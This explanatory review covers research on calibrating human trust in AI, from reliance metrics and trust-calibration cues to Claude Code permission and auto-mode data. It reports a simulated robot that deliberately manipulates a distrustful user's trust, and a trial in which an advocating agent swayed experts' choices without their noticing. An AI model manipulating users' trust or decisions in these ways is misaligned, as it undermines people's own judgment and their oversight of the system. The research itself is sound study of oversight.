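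They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Cases of agreement don't count, since nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. The *appropriate* reliance level is the level of an ideal chooser who knows how likely each side is to be right, given the information available, and picks the answer with the better expected result. A person over-relies on the AI if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

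The framework compares a person's result with three reference results. The *rational baseline* is the result of always following the AI or always following the person's own judgment, whichever is better. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal chooser's result. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best result the ideal chooser could get if it had to follow the AI as often as the person did.

In Anna's case, suppose 40 of the 60 disputed bills are printed and 20 are handwritten. The program is right on 36 of the printed bills and 4 of the handwritten ones. The ideal chooser can see whether each bill is printed or handwritten, but has no other useful information.

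| Who decides | Bills on which the program's reading is used | Correct amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | None | 20 |
| Program alone (baseline) | All 60 | 40 |
| Ideal chooser (benchmark) | 40 printed | 52 |
| Ideal chooser who must use the program's reading 42 times | 40 printed, 2 handwritten | 50.8 |
| Anna, after seeing the program's reading | 30 printed, 12 handwritten | 38 |

Anna falls 14 bills short of the ideal chooser. Guo and colleagues divide such a gap into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Anna's reliance loss is 1.2 bills (52 − 50.8) and her discrimination loss is 12.8 bills (50.8 − 38). Her reliance level of 70% is close to the ideal 67%, so persuading her to trust the program a little less would hardly help. She needs to learn that it struggles with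 handwriting.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline, which is 12 bills in this example. That difference is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of using the better one throughout. If some errors are more serious than others, the calculation weights each error by its seriousness instead of counting bills.

They then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from people choosing the wrong questions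 on which to accept its advice.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal chooser would have gained little from consulting them. Almost no form of assistance brought people up to the level of the AI working alone, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying cooperation. Even so, the experiment showed that telling people how accurate the AI was led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

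In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants assessed the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. No fixed rule linked the two answers, so even a person's own estimate of the risk did not reliably predict their decision.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well the ideal chooser can do, which is hard to establish when no two cases are alike. Each hotel review appears with only one outcome, so a chooser built from the same data would pick the right answer by hindsight. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark in their main analysis, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and reached the same conclusions. Anna's example doesn't have this problem because it has only two kinds of bill.

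### Where ratings and behaviour come apart

Scoring decisions matters partly because people's questionnaire answers don't predict their decisions well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425. Their answers explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice and only 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

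Higher trust ratings can even accompany less reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared 88 people who described themselves as advanced or expert investors with 152 less experienced ones, all of whom received advice from an AI. The experienced investors gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust but moved less towards its advice. This analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reported experience. Still, someone with more confidence in their own judgment could plausibly think well of an adviser and not follow it, as Lee and Moray's results would predict.

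Part of the trouble may lie in the questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the one researchers use most often, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven positive statements about a system and five negative ones, and its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. In the test, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then filled in the questionnaire. Their answers did not fit a single scale, and fitted better when trust and distrust were scored separately.

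Many researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all twelve answers, which can hide real differences. Suppose answers run from 1 to 7. Noah, who is enthusiastic about his AI system but also afraid of it, averages 6 on the trust statements and 6.8 on the distrust statements. Olga, who has hardly thought about hers, averages 2 and 1.2. After the reversal, both get an overall score of 4. Noah might check his system constantly while Olga ignores hers, but their scores would not show this difference.

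People's satisfaction can also fail to reflect how well a system serves them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Those with a stronger model got better deals, but those with a weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports average fairness ratings of 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger. Of the 28 people who used both in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker model. All the participants were volunteers from the company that made the models, so the pilot cannot show how common this would be elsewhere. They also had little chance to see what a better agent would have achieved.

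### Anthropic's trial with analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that experts who work with an AI agent are often assumed to keep the important decisions for themselves. In October 2026 the company published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what causes what. Using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each analysed an advisory programme run by a fictional farmers' cooperative and recommended whether to extend it.

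The analysts in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could estimate the effect for all member farms or only for those enrolled in the programme. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

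The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report on the trial, gives the range across the four choices as 81% to 92%. The coin flip would have produced a match half the time even if the agent had no influence. If the agent determined a share p of the choices and the rest matched only by chance, then p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.86, so p is 72%. The paper's estimate of the effect is also 72 percentage points.

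According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who already favoured one option switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. The agent therefore changed many existing opinions, as well as giving opinions to analysts who had none.

The analysts' accounts gave little sign of this influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who completed the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though it had swayed them about as much as it had swayed the rest.

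That 52% were not necessarily wrong about the recommendation, since the agent had less direct influence on it than on the choices of method. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect on the recommendation was 17 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this p-value came from a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction and is easier to pass.

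However, the agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly. The analysts compared their estimate of the programme's benefit with a fixed threshold, and the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin flips had assigned for those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore apply the threshold independently and feel that the recommendation was their own, but still have reached it because of a coin flip.

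The trial has important limits. It covered one task, and the researchers set the agents up to advocate, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also reports. An agent that presented both options evenly would probably have less influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Anthropic was also studying its own product, although the finding that the product sways experts without their noticing is unflattering.

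The trial also does not show that the analysts relied on the agent too much. Both options were defensible, so the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues do not apply, and an analyst who accepted a sound argument may have decided well. Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 others who chose to work without one. The second group had less experience, so this difference does not prove that the agent prevented errors. The trial is strong evidence that asking experts whose decision it was may not reveal how much an agent influenced it.

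### Why some researchers still measure trust

Scharowski and colleagues reject studying decisions alone, even if trust ratings predict behaviour poorly, because they argue that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance.

They argue that we cannot tell from behaviour alone why a person relied on a system, and the reason affects what would help. Anna might accept the program's readings of handwritten bills because she thinks they are accurate, or because she is too tired to compare them with the bills. Her discrimination loss would be the same either way. Showing her the program's error rate on handwriting could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

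The reason for a decision also affects what people do when conditions change. Suppose Mara's brother Pavel runs a second shop with the same 90% reliable agent. Both rightly delegate every complaint, but Mara believes the agent is 99% reliable, while Pavel correctly believes it is 90% reliable. Then a new law raises the time lost to a failure from 60 minutes to 120. The break-even reliability rises from 85.7% to 92.3%, and both should stop delegating unless they check the replies.

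Pavel stops, because his estimate is now below the break-even point. Mara's is still above it, so she carries on and loses an average of 3 minutes per complaint (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3). Before the law changed, Pavel and Mara had made the same decisions, so no measure of those decisions could have distinguished them. Asking each how often they expected the agent to fail would have revealed the difference.

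## 2020 to 2026: systems that detect miscalibrated trust and respond

People who trust a system too much need correction while they are still using it, before researchers know whether the person or the system was right and can score the decision. Some researchers have therefore built systems that infer overtrust or distrust from people's behavior and respond immediately.

### A display of changing confidence

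*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied the forerunner of these systems, an aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. It informed pilots but did not observe them. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

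The pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. In Lee and See's terms, the display supported temporal specificity, because it helped pilots judge when to doubt the aid.

Better information does not always change what people do. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. McGuirl and Sarter's display also relied on each pilot to notice a change and act on it, and it showed the same information whether the pilot ignored it or followed it closely.

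### Inferring overtrust from choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a system that responds only when a person seems to trust it wrongly. Their method compares three probabilities:

- *P(auto)*, the chance that the automation does a task correctly;
- *P(man)*, the chance that the person does it correctly by hand;
- *P(trust)*, the person's own estimate of P(auto).

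Overtrust means that P(trust) is higher than P(auto), but the system cannot observe P(trust). Okamura and Yamada therefore used Lee and Moray's finding that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves. If a person chooses the automation, the system infers that they think it is better at the task than they are. If it is actually worse, the system counts the choice as overtrust. The system counts it as distrust when the person works by hand although the automation would do better.

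The participants flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints and had to inspect 22 of them for potholes within 8.5 minutes. At each checkpoint, they could look at the road image themselves or let the drone inspect it. For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator showed its reliability throughout. The researchers had told the participants that people averaged 75% accuracy by hand, so inspecting by hand was the better choice after the storm began.

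The system responded to a participant's choice of automatic inspection during the storm only if the participant had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. In this invented example, Rosa inspects checkpoints 8 and 9 by hand.

| Checkpoint | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's choice | Automatic | Manual | Manual | Automatic | Automatic | Manual |
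| Counts as overtrust | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| System responds | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The system responded with a *trust calibration cue* just after the participant pressed the button. One group saw a red warning triangle, one heard a falling tone, one saw the drone with cartoon eyes, and one read the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue. The analysis included 116 of the 194 participants. The others had steered the drone too far from the road to inspect enough checkpoints.

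| Group | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without cues did not change its behaviour significantly, despite the thunder, the darkness and the falling indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand during the storm than before it. During the storm, the message group inspected significantly more by hand than the groups with no cue or with cartoon eyes, and no other pair of groups differed significantly on this measure. The message group was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

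The differences in the share of correct inspections were not significant, but they were about as large as the change in behaviour would produce. During the storm, participants were right on 86% of the roads they inspected by hand, and the drone was right on 50%. A group that inspects 22% of roads by hand should therefore get about 58% right overall (0.22 × 86 + 0.78 × 50), and one that inspects 63% by hand should get about 73%. The message probably improved accuracy, but the groups of 18 to 29 people were too small to confirm it.

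The experiment is weaker evidence that the cues changed people's trust. The message practically told people to choose differently, and it appeared only when that was good advice, so someone could have followed it without trusting the drone any less. A group that received the same message at random moments would have shown whether people weighed the message or just obeyed it. Every group could also see the reliability indicator, so the results show that adding a cue to a constant display helped, but not that a well-timed cue works better than a constant one.

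The rule also ignores reasons to use automation other than accuracy. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15, plus 10 seconds to reach the next checkpoint. At that pace, a participant who wanted to finish all 22 checkpoints in time could inspect at most 14 by hand. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P(man) by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task manually. If a person is right 86% of the time and the automation 80%, a factor of 0.9 lowers the person's figure to 77%, and the system no longer classifies relying on the automation as overtrust. Someone has to choose the factor, however, and if it is set too high, the system would classify reasonable delegation as overtrust.

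A system that reads permission logs in this way would need a measure of how well the person and the automation each do the task. In the experiment, the researchers set the drone's reliability themselves, but Anna's program has no such figure for the plumber's next bill.

### Kinds of intervention and measurement

Most attempts to correct trust do not adapt to the person. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and sorted their interventions by four distinctions:

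- whether they come during use, or before or after it;
- whether they give people evidence about what the system can do, or raise trust by other means, such as a human-like appearance;
- whether they are *static*, treating all users alike, or *adaptive*, responding to a user's current overtrust or distrust;
- whether they describe the system's performance or explain how it works.

McGuirl and Sarter's display is static because it does not depend on what the pilot does, even though its content changes. Okamura and Yamada's cue is adaptive because it responds to the user's behavior. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that an adaptive system takes over part of the burden of calibrating trust. With a static warning, miscalibrated trust looks like the user's failure to learn, but with an adaptive one, the system may also have failed to respond.

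The results of the 96 papers were mixed. Confidence displays and reliability updates helped in several experiments but sometimes increased workload. Explanations helped in some experiments but not in others. People can also overtrust the cues meant to correct their trust. In one experiment, participants relied too much on cues about a system's uncertainty when those cues were unreliable. If Anna's program warned her about doubtful bills, she might stop checking the others.

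Wischnewski and colleagues also found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude. The most common method compares trust in a reliable system with trust in an unreliable one. If people rate the first at 6 out of 7 and the second at 5, they can tell the two apart, but a rating of 5 may still be far too high. Other researchers calculate how closely trust follows reliability, but a person whose trust falls from 90 to 40 when reliability falls from 90% to 80% moves in the right direction and still overreacts.

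In 18 papers, researchers compared people's behaviour with an ideal, as Okamura and Yamada did. Jensen and colleagues, for example, rewarded participants for searching images for dangerous vehicles quickly and accurately, and worked out how many images participants should hand to an automated aid. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as distrust. But participants may also have handed over more images just to save work.

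Wischnewski and colleagues consider this approach feasible only when a person can accept or reject each of a system's decisions. When someone hands over a whole task, as with an automated car, a researcher can at most observe when that person takes back control. A standing permission poses the same difficulty, since it may require no further decisions for months. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so there was little evidence about how well such corrections work outside experiments.

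### Making people decide first

A system can also try to prevent overreliance without detecting it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, they tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick judgments and push people to think.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some worked without AI. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one version also noted when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs were meant to make participants think by having them make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

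Together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two that showed explanations immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Because this result combines three designs, it does not show how much deciding first reduces overreliance by itself. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

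People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder and liked and trusted less. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most effective protection against overreliance. The forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought than to those who don't.

Deciding first also helps a reviewer, because it records the person's own answer, which Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios require. But if Mara had to draft her own reply to every complaint before seeing the agent's, she would lose most of the 10 minutes the agent saves her. She could do this for a small sample instead.

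### CRiDiT: estimating both sides of the gap

Okamura and Yamada inferred overtrust without giving trust a numerical value. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) present a method that estimates a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness on the same scale from 0 to 1, and responds when the two differ too much. They built it into a chatbot and tested it with 15 people, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps.

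The human estimate starts from a questionnaire. At each step, the participant accepts or rejects the chatbot's answer and gives four ratings, such as how reliable the answer seems. The acceptance decision has a weight of 0.845 and the ratings 0.155, so behavior counts more than five times as much as self-report.

The machine estimate is based on a total weight of 1, divided among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". It equals the "trustworthy" weight plus half the "undecided" weight. At the start, these weights are 0.85 and 0.15, which gives 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A hidden observer then records good and bad events, and sometimes causes them by having the chatbot make a mistake, correct it or explain itself. When new evidence contradicts the old, the calculation divides the disputed weight between them according to their strength,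 so a serious fault still lowers the estimate after a long good record.

The gap is the human estimate minus the machine estimate. A gap above a threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as distrust. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would react soonest where mistakes seemed most serious. The table follows one participant without legal training.

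| Step | Event | Human estimate | Machine estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the session | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The observer inserts a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The observer inserts another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The participant reacts | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
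| 9 | The participant finds an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | The participant has read an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

The largest gap, at step 5, is partly due to timing. The observer recorded the flaw before the participant had seen the answer that contained it. A reviewer who did not account for this would wrongly blame the participant for missing the flaw.

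The starting values caused a similar problem. Human estimates began between 0.540 and 0.746, so participants in all 15 sessions appeared to distrust the chatbot before it had answered anything. A score on general knowledge questions is weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles a particular employment dispute, so the participants' caution may have been sensible.

### What the warnings did

When CRiDiT detected overtrust, it displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." The human estimate changed less often when this warning appeared without any action by the observer (5 of 26 steps, 19%) than when trust was well calibrated and the design called for no warning (10 of 29 steps, 34%).

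The warning may still have been useful, since its instruction was to check the answer, not to trust the chatbot less. A participant who checked carefully, found no error and accepted the answer would have followed the warning, but the human estimate might not have changed, and the log would have shown only the acceptance.

The chatbot's corrections seemed to work better. They narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the observer prompted one, but they did so by raising the machine estimate, because the observer recorded each correction as good evidence. The human estimate rose on three of those six steps. Additional explanations, which the design prescribed for overtrust, raised the human estimate on three of four overtrust steps and narrowed the gap on only one.

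Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their system, not of its effect on users. The observer chose when to step in, often after trust had dropped. The numbers used to turn events and ratings into estimates are also the researchers' own unvalidated guesses.

### The wrong thresholds in the log

The log's field for the threshold in force was unreliable. One session had a threshold of zero throughout, and three had the value for a different kind of task. A gap of 0.07 counts as overtrust at the legal threshold of 0.06 but as good calibration at the hiring threshold of 0.08. With a threshold of zero, almost every step counts as miscalibrated.

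Ding and colleagues therefore ignored the logged verdicts and recomputed each one from the two estimates and the intended threshold. They found that 103 of the 144 steps were miscalibrated, 55 through overtrust and 48 through distrust. This was possible only because the log included the estimates as well as the verdicts. If the chatbot itself used the wrong thresholds during those sessions, the recomputed verdicts do not show which warnings the participants saw.

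The session in the table may show this fault. Ding and colleagues report that the gap of −0.072 at step 3 triggered no response, although it exceeds the legal threshold. Use of the hiring threshold would explain the lack of response.

Even the right thresholds did not work as intended. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but their gaps were smaller, so they exceeded it on only 64% of steps, while hiring and finance tasks exceeded theirs on 69% and 82%. Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should keep track of the evidence behind each estimate and not act on the gap between them alone. A gap of 0.15 could mean either that the person is too trusting or that the machine estimate is too low.

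### Could such a system steer its user?

A system that can correct its user's trust can also exploit it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot that takes its user's trust into account when it plans. In one version, the robot assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it suggests, and it deliberately manipulated the person's trust. Suppose Kira does the opposite of what her drone recommends whenever she distrusts it. A drone programmed only to finish the task could get her to turn left by recommending right, without needing to regain her trust. The paper warns that such behaviour may help with the task at first but later lead people to abandon the robot. No people took part, so the simulations show what a planner might do if users behaved as assumed, not how real users would respond.

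Manipulation can happen without a robot planning it, because a company that earns more when its customers delegate more has a motive to correct their distrust promptly and leave their overtrust alone. Research has also tended to focus on increasing trust. Ding and colleagues observe that methods of correcting trust have concentrated on disuse, and Wischnewski and colleagues found many health papers that tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

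Calibration differs from persuasion in its aim, because its target is set outside the company's interests. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust rather than only increasing it, and includes strategies for lowering excessive trust. But calibration also requires evidence of how well the system performs. CRiDiT's message for distrustful users was "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency." Its rules called for this message at the start of every session, based on a general knowledge score. No one intended to mislead the participants, but the system was set to encourage reliance without evidence to support it.

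Another reply is to leave the judgment to the user. *Trust by Design* (2026) describes CASELy, a conversational learning aid that asks reflective questions and avoids giving advice. Users can check its feedback against their own answers and decide what to do. This gives the system less opportunity to steer them, though its choice of questions can still influence them. The approach suits a learning aid better than a program that pays bills, which has to act as well as ask questions.

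Every interface affects trust, so designers cannot avoid influencing users. Wischnewski and colleagues make this point about robots, because people will react to a robot's appearance whatever its designers intend. They leave open whether it is acceptable to raise trust by means unrelated to what a system can do. There is a good case against this when money or safety is at stake. If Anna's program shows her its error rate on handwritten bills, she can check the figure against her own bills and reject it if it is wrong. She has no such check on a friendly face, which would raise her trust just as much if the program failed half the time.

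The objection is therefore strongest against systems that adjust trust without showing their evidence, and weaker against those that show it and let the user disagree. It also affects how a reviewer reads a log. If Anna revokes a permission a minute after the program warned her about handwritten bills, she may have had her own doubts, been persuaded by the evidence in the warning, or simply obeyed it. A reviewer who does not know about the warning would credit her with noticing the problem herself.

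## 2025 to 2026: what the permission records of AI agents show

Okamura and Yamada's drone and the CRiDiT chatbot recorded people's decisions for an experiment. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, produce similar records during ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's original default setting, in which the agent asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Over time, people stopped paying close attention to what they approved, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

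### What the record contains

Sami, a programmer, asks a coding agent to fix a bug in his web shop. Before running a test, the agent shows him a permission prompt with the command. He can approve the command once, approve it for future use too, or refuse it. He can also write an *allow-rule*, a line in a settings file that lets a whole class of commands run without a prompt, or switch to automatic approval of everything. He can interrupt the agent while it works.

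| What Sami does | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| Approves one test run | Delegation of one action |
| Approves the agent's plan for fixing the bug | Delegation of one task, though single steps may still need approval |
| Adds a rule that allows all test commands | Delegation of a standing class of actions |
| Turns on automatic approval | Delegation of every action in the session |
| Refuses to let the agent delete a folder | Neither, because the agent never had this authority |
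| Stops the agent halfway through an edit | Revocation for the rest of that turn |
| Removes the rule for test commands | Revocation of a standing permission |

A rule can permit much more than its wording suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. If Sami allows Python so that the agent can run his tests, his log would suggest trust with high functional specificity, even though he has given the agent almost unlimited authority.

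### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the use of automatic approval and interruption varies with experience among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

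Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests that trust builds steadily. It attributes the interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong.

The same figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so even users who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day started with manual approval. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people changing this setting as they get to know the product. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input and therefore more interruptions.

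The averages also change when people stop using the agent. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% (20 of 50) although nobody has changed their behaviour. The users with 750 sessions were unusual. Someone who signed up on 19 September had to average about five sessions a day to reach that number by the study's publication on 18 February.

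The rise in automatic approval could also directly explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose that people, whatever their experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. The overall rate is then 5% when 20% of turns use automatic approval (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1) and 9% when 40% do. These invented rates match Anthropic's figures without assuming that anyone became more watchful. Comparing new and experienced users within the same approval mode would help separate the two explanations.

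Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of distrust. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% of cases, the user wanted to add missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If a user stops the agent to tell it which database they use, the log shows a revocation, but the user may trust the agent as much as before.

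### Do people delegate too little?

Anthropic concludes from the study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which would be disuse in Lee and See's terms. One piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time the agent ran.

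The estimate would not show disuse even if the units matched. By the break-even rule, an agent that succeeds half the time is worth using unchecked only if the loss from a failure is smaller than the saving from a success. Few people would use such an agent unchecked for five hours of work.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more informative because they cover both delegation and capability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company may be better than most people at noticing when its product improves.

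### Why an approval rate says little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It took this as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is careful if dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and one who approves without reading approves 100%. The table adds two reviewers who approve 97%.

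| Reviewer | Refusals in 10,000 prompts | Approval rate | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 10 | 99.9% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 300 | 97% | 0.3 on average |
| Refuses everything dangerous and 290 harmless commands | 300 | 97% | 10 |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops almost none of the dangerous commands and the other stops all of them. To tell them apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous. If dangerous commands are as rare as they are in the table, most of the 3% of commands that real users refuse must be harmless. Users may refuse these because the agent has misunderstood the task or because they would rather do that step themselves.

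Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, so it is unlikely that they approve whatever appears on the screen. This does not show that they read plans more carefully than prompts, because a plan combines many steps and users may reject it over any one of them. If a plan has 16 steps and the user would independently refuse each one 3% of the time, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, so users could be equally strict with plans and prompts.

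Approval rates are therefore a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. A large number of approvals would meet that standard only if someone had checked that the approved actions were right.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

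Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

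The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a program called a classifier sorts actions into those that may go ahead and those it blocks. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table below is based on the published figures.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
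| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring each command to pass the check and get a tester's approval would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone, so human approval added very little protection in this test.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were more likely paying less attention than gaining trust in the agent, though their approvals alone would suggest growing trust. Fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that the next will be harmless too, so reading less closely can be a reasonable way to save effort. But a person who has not read a command has formed no view of it, so their approval is closer to a habit than to a judgment.

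Anthropic, the vendor, published this evidence to explain why auto mode would become the default in its own product. Like the operators of the simulated plants, the testers had little to lose, because they knew they were in a study and nothing they valued was on the machine. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones could be harder for both the testers and the check to catch.

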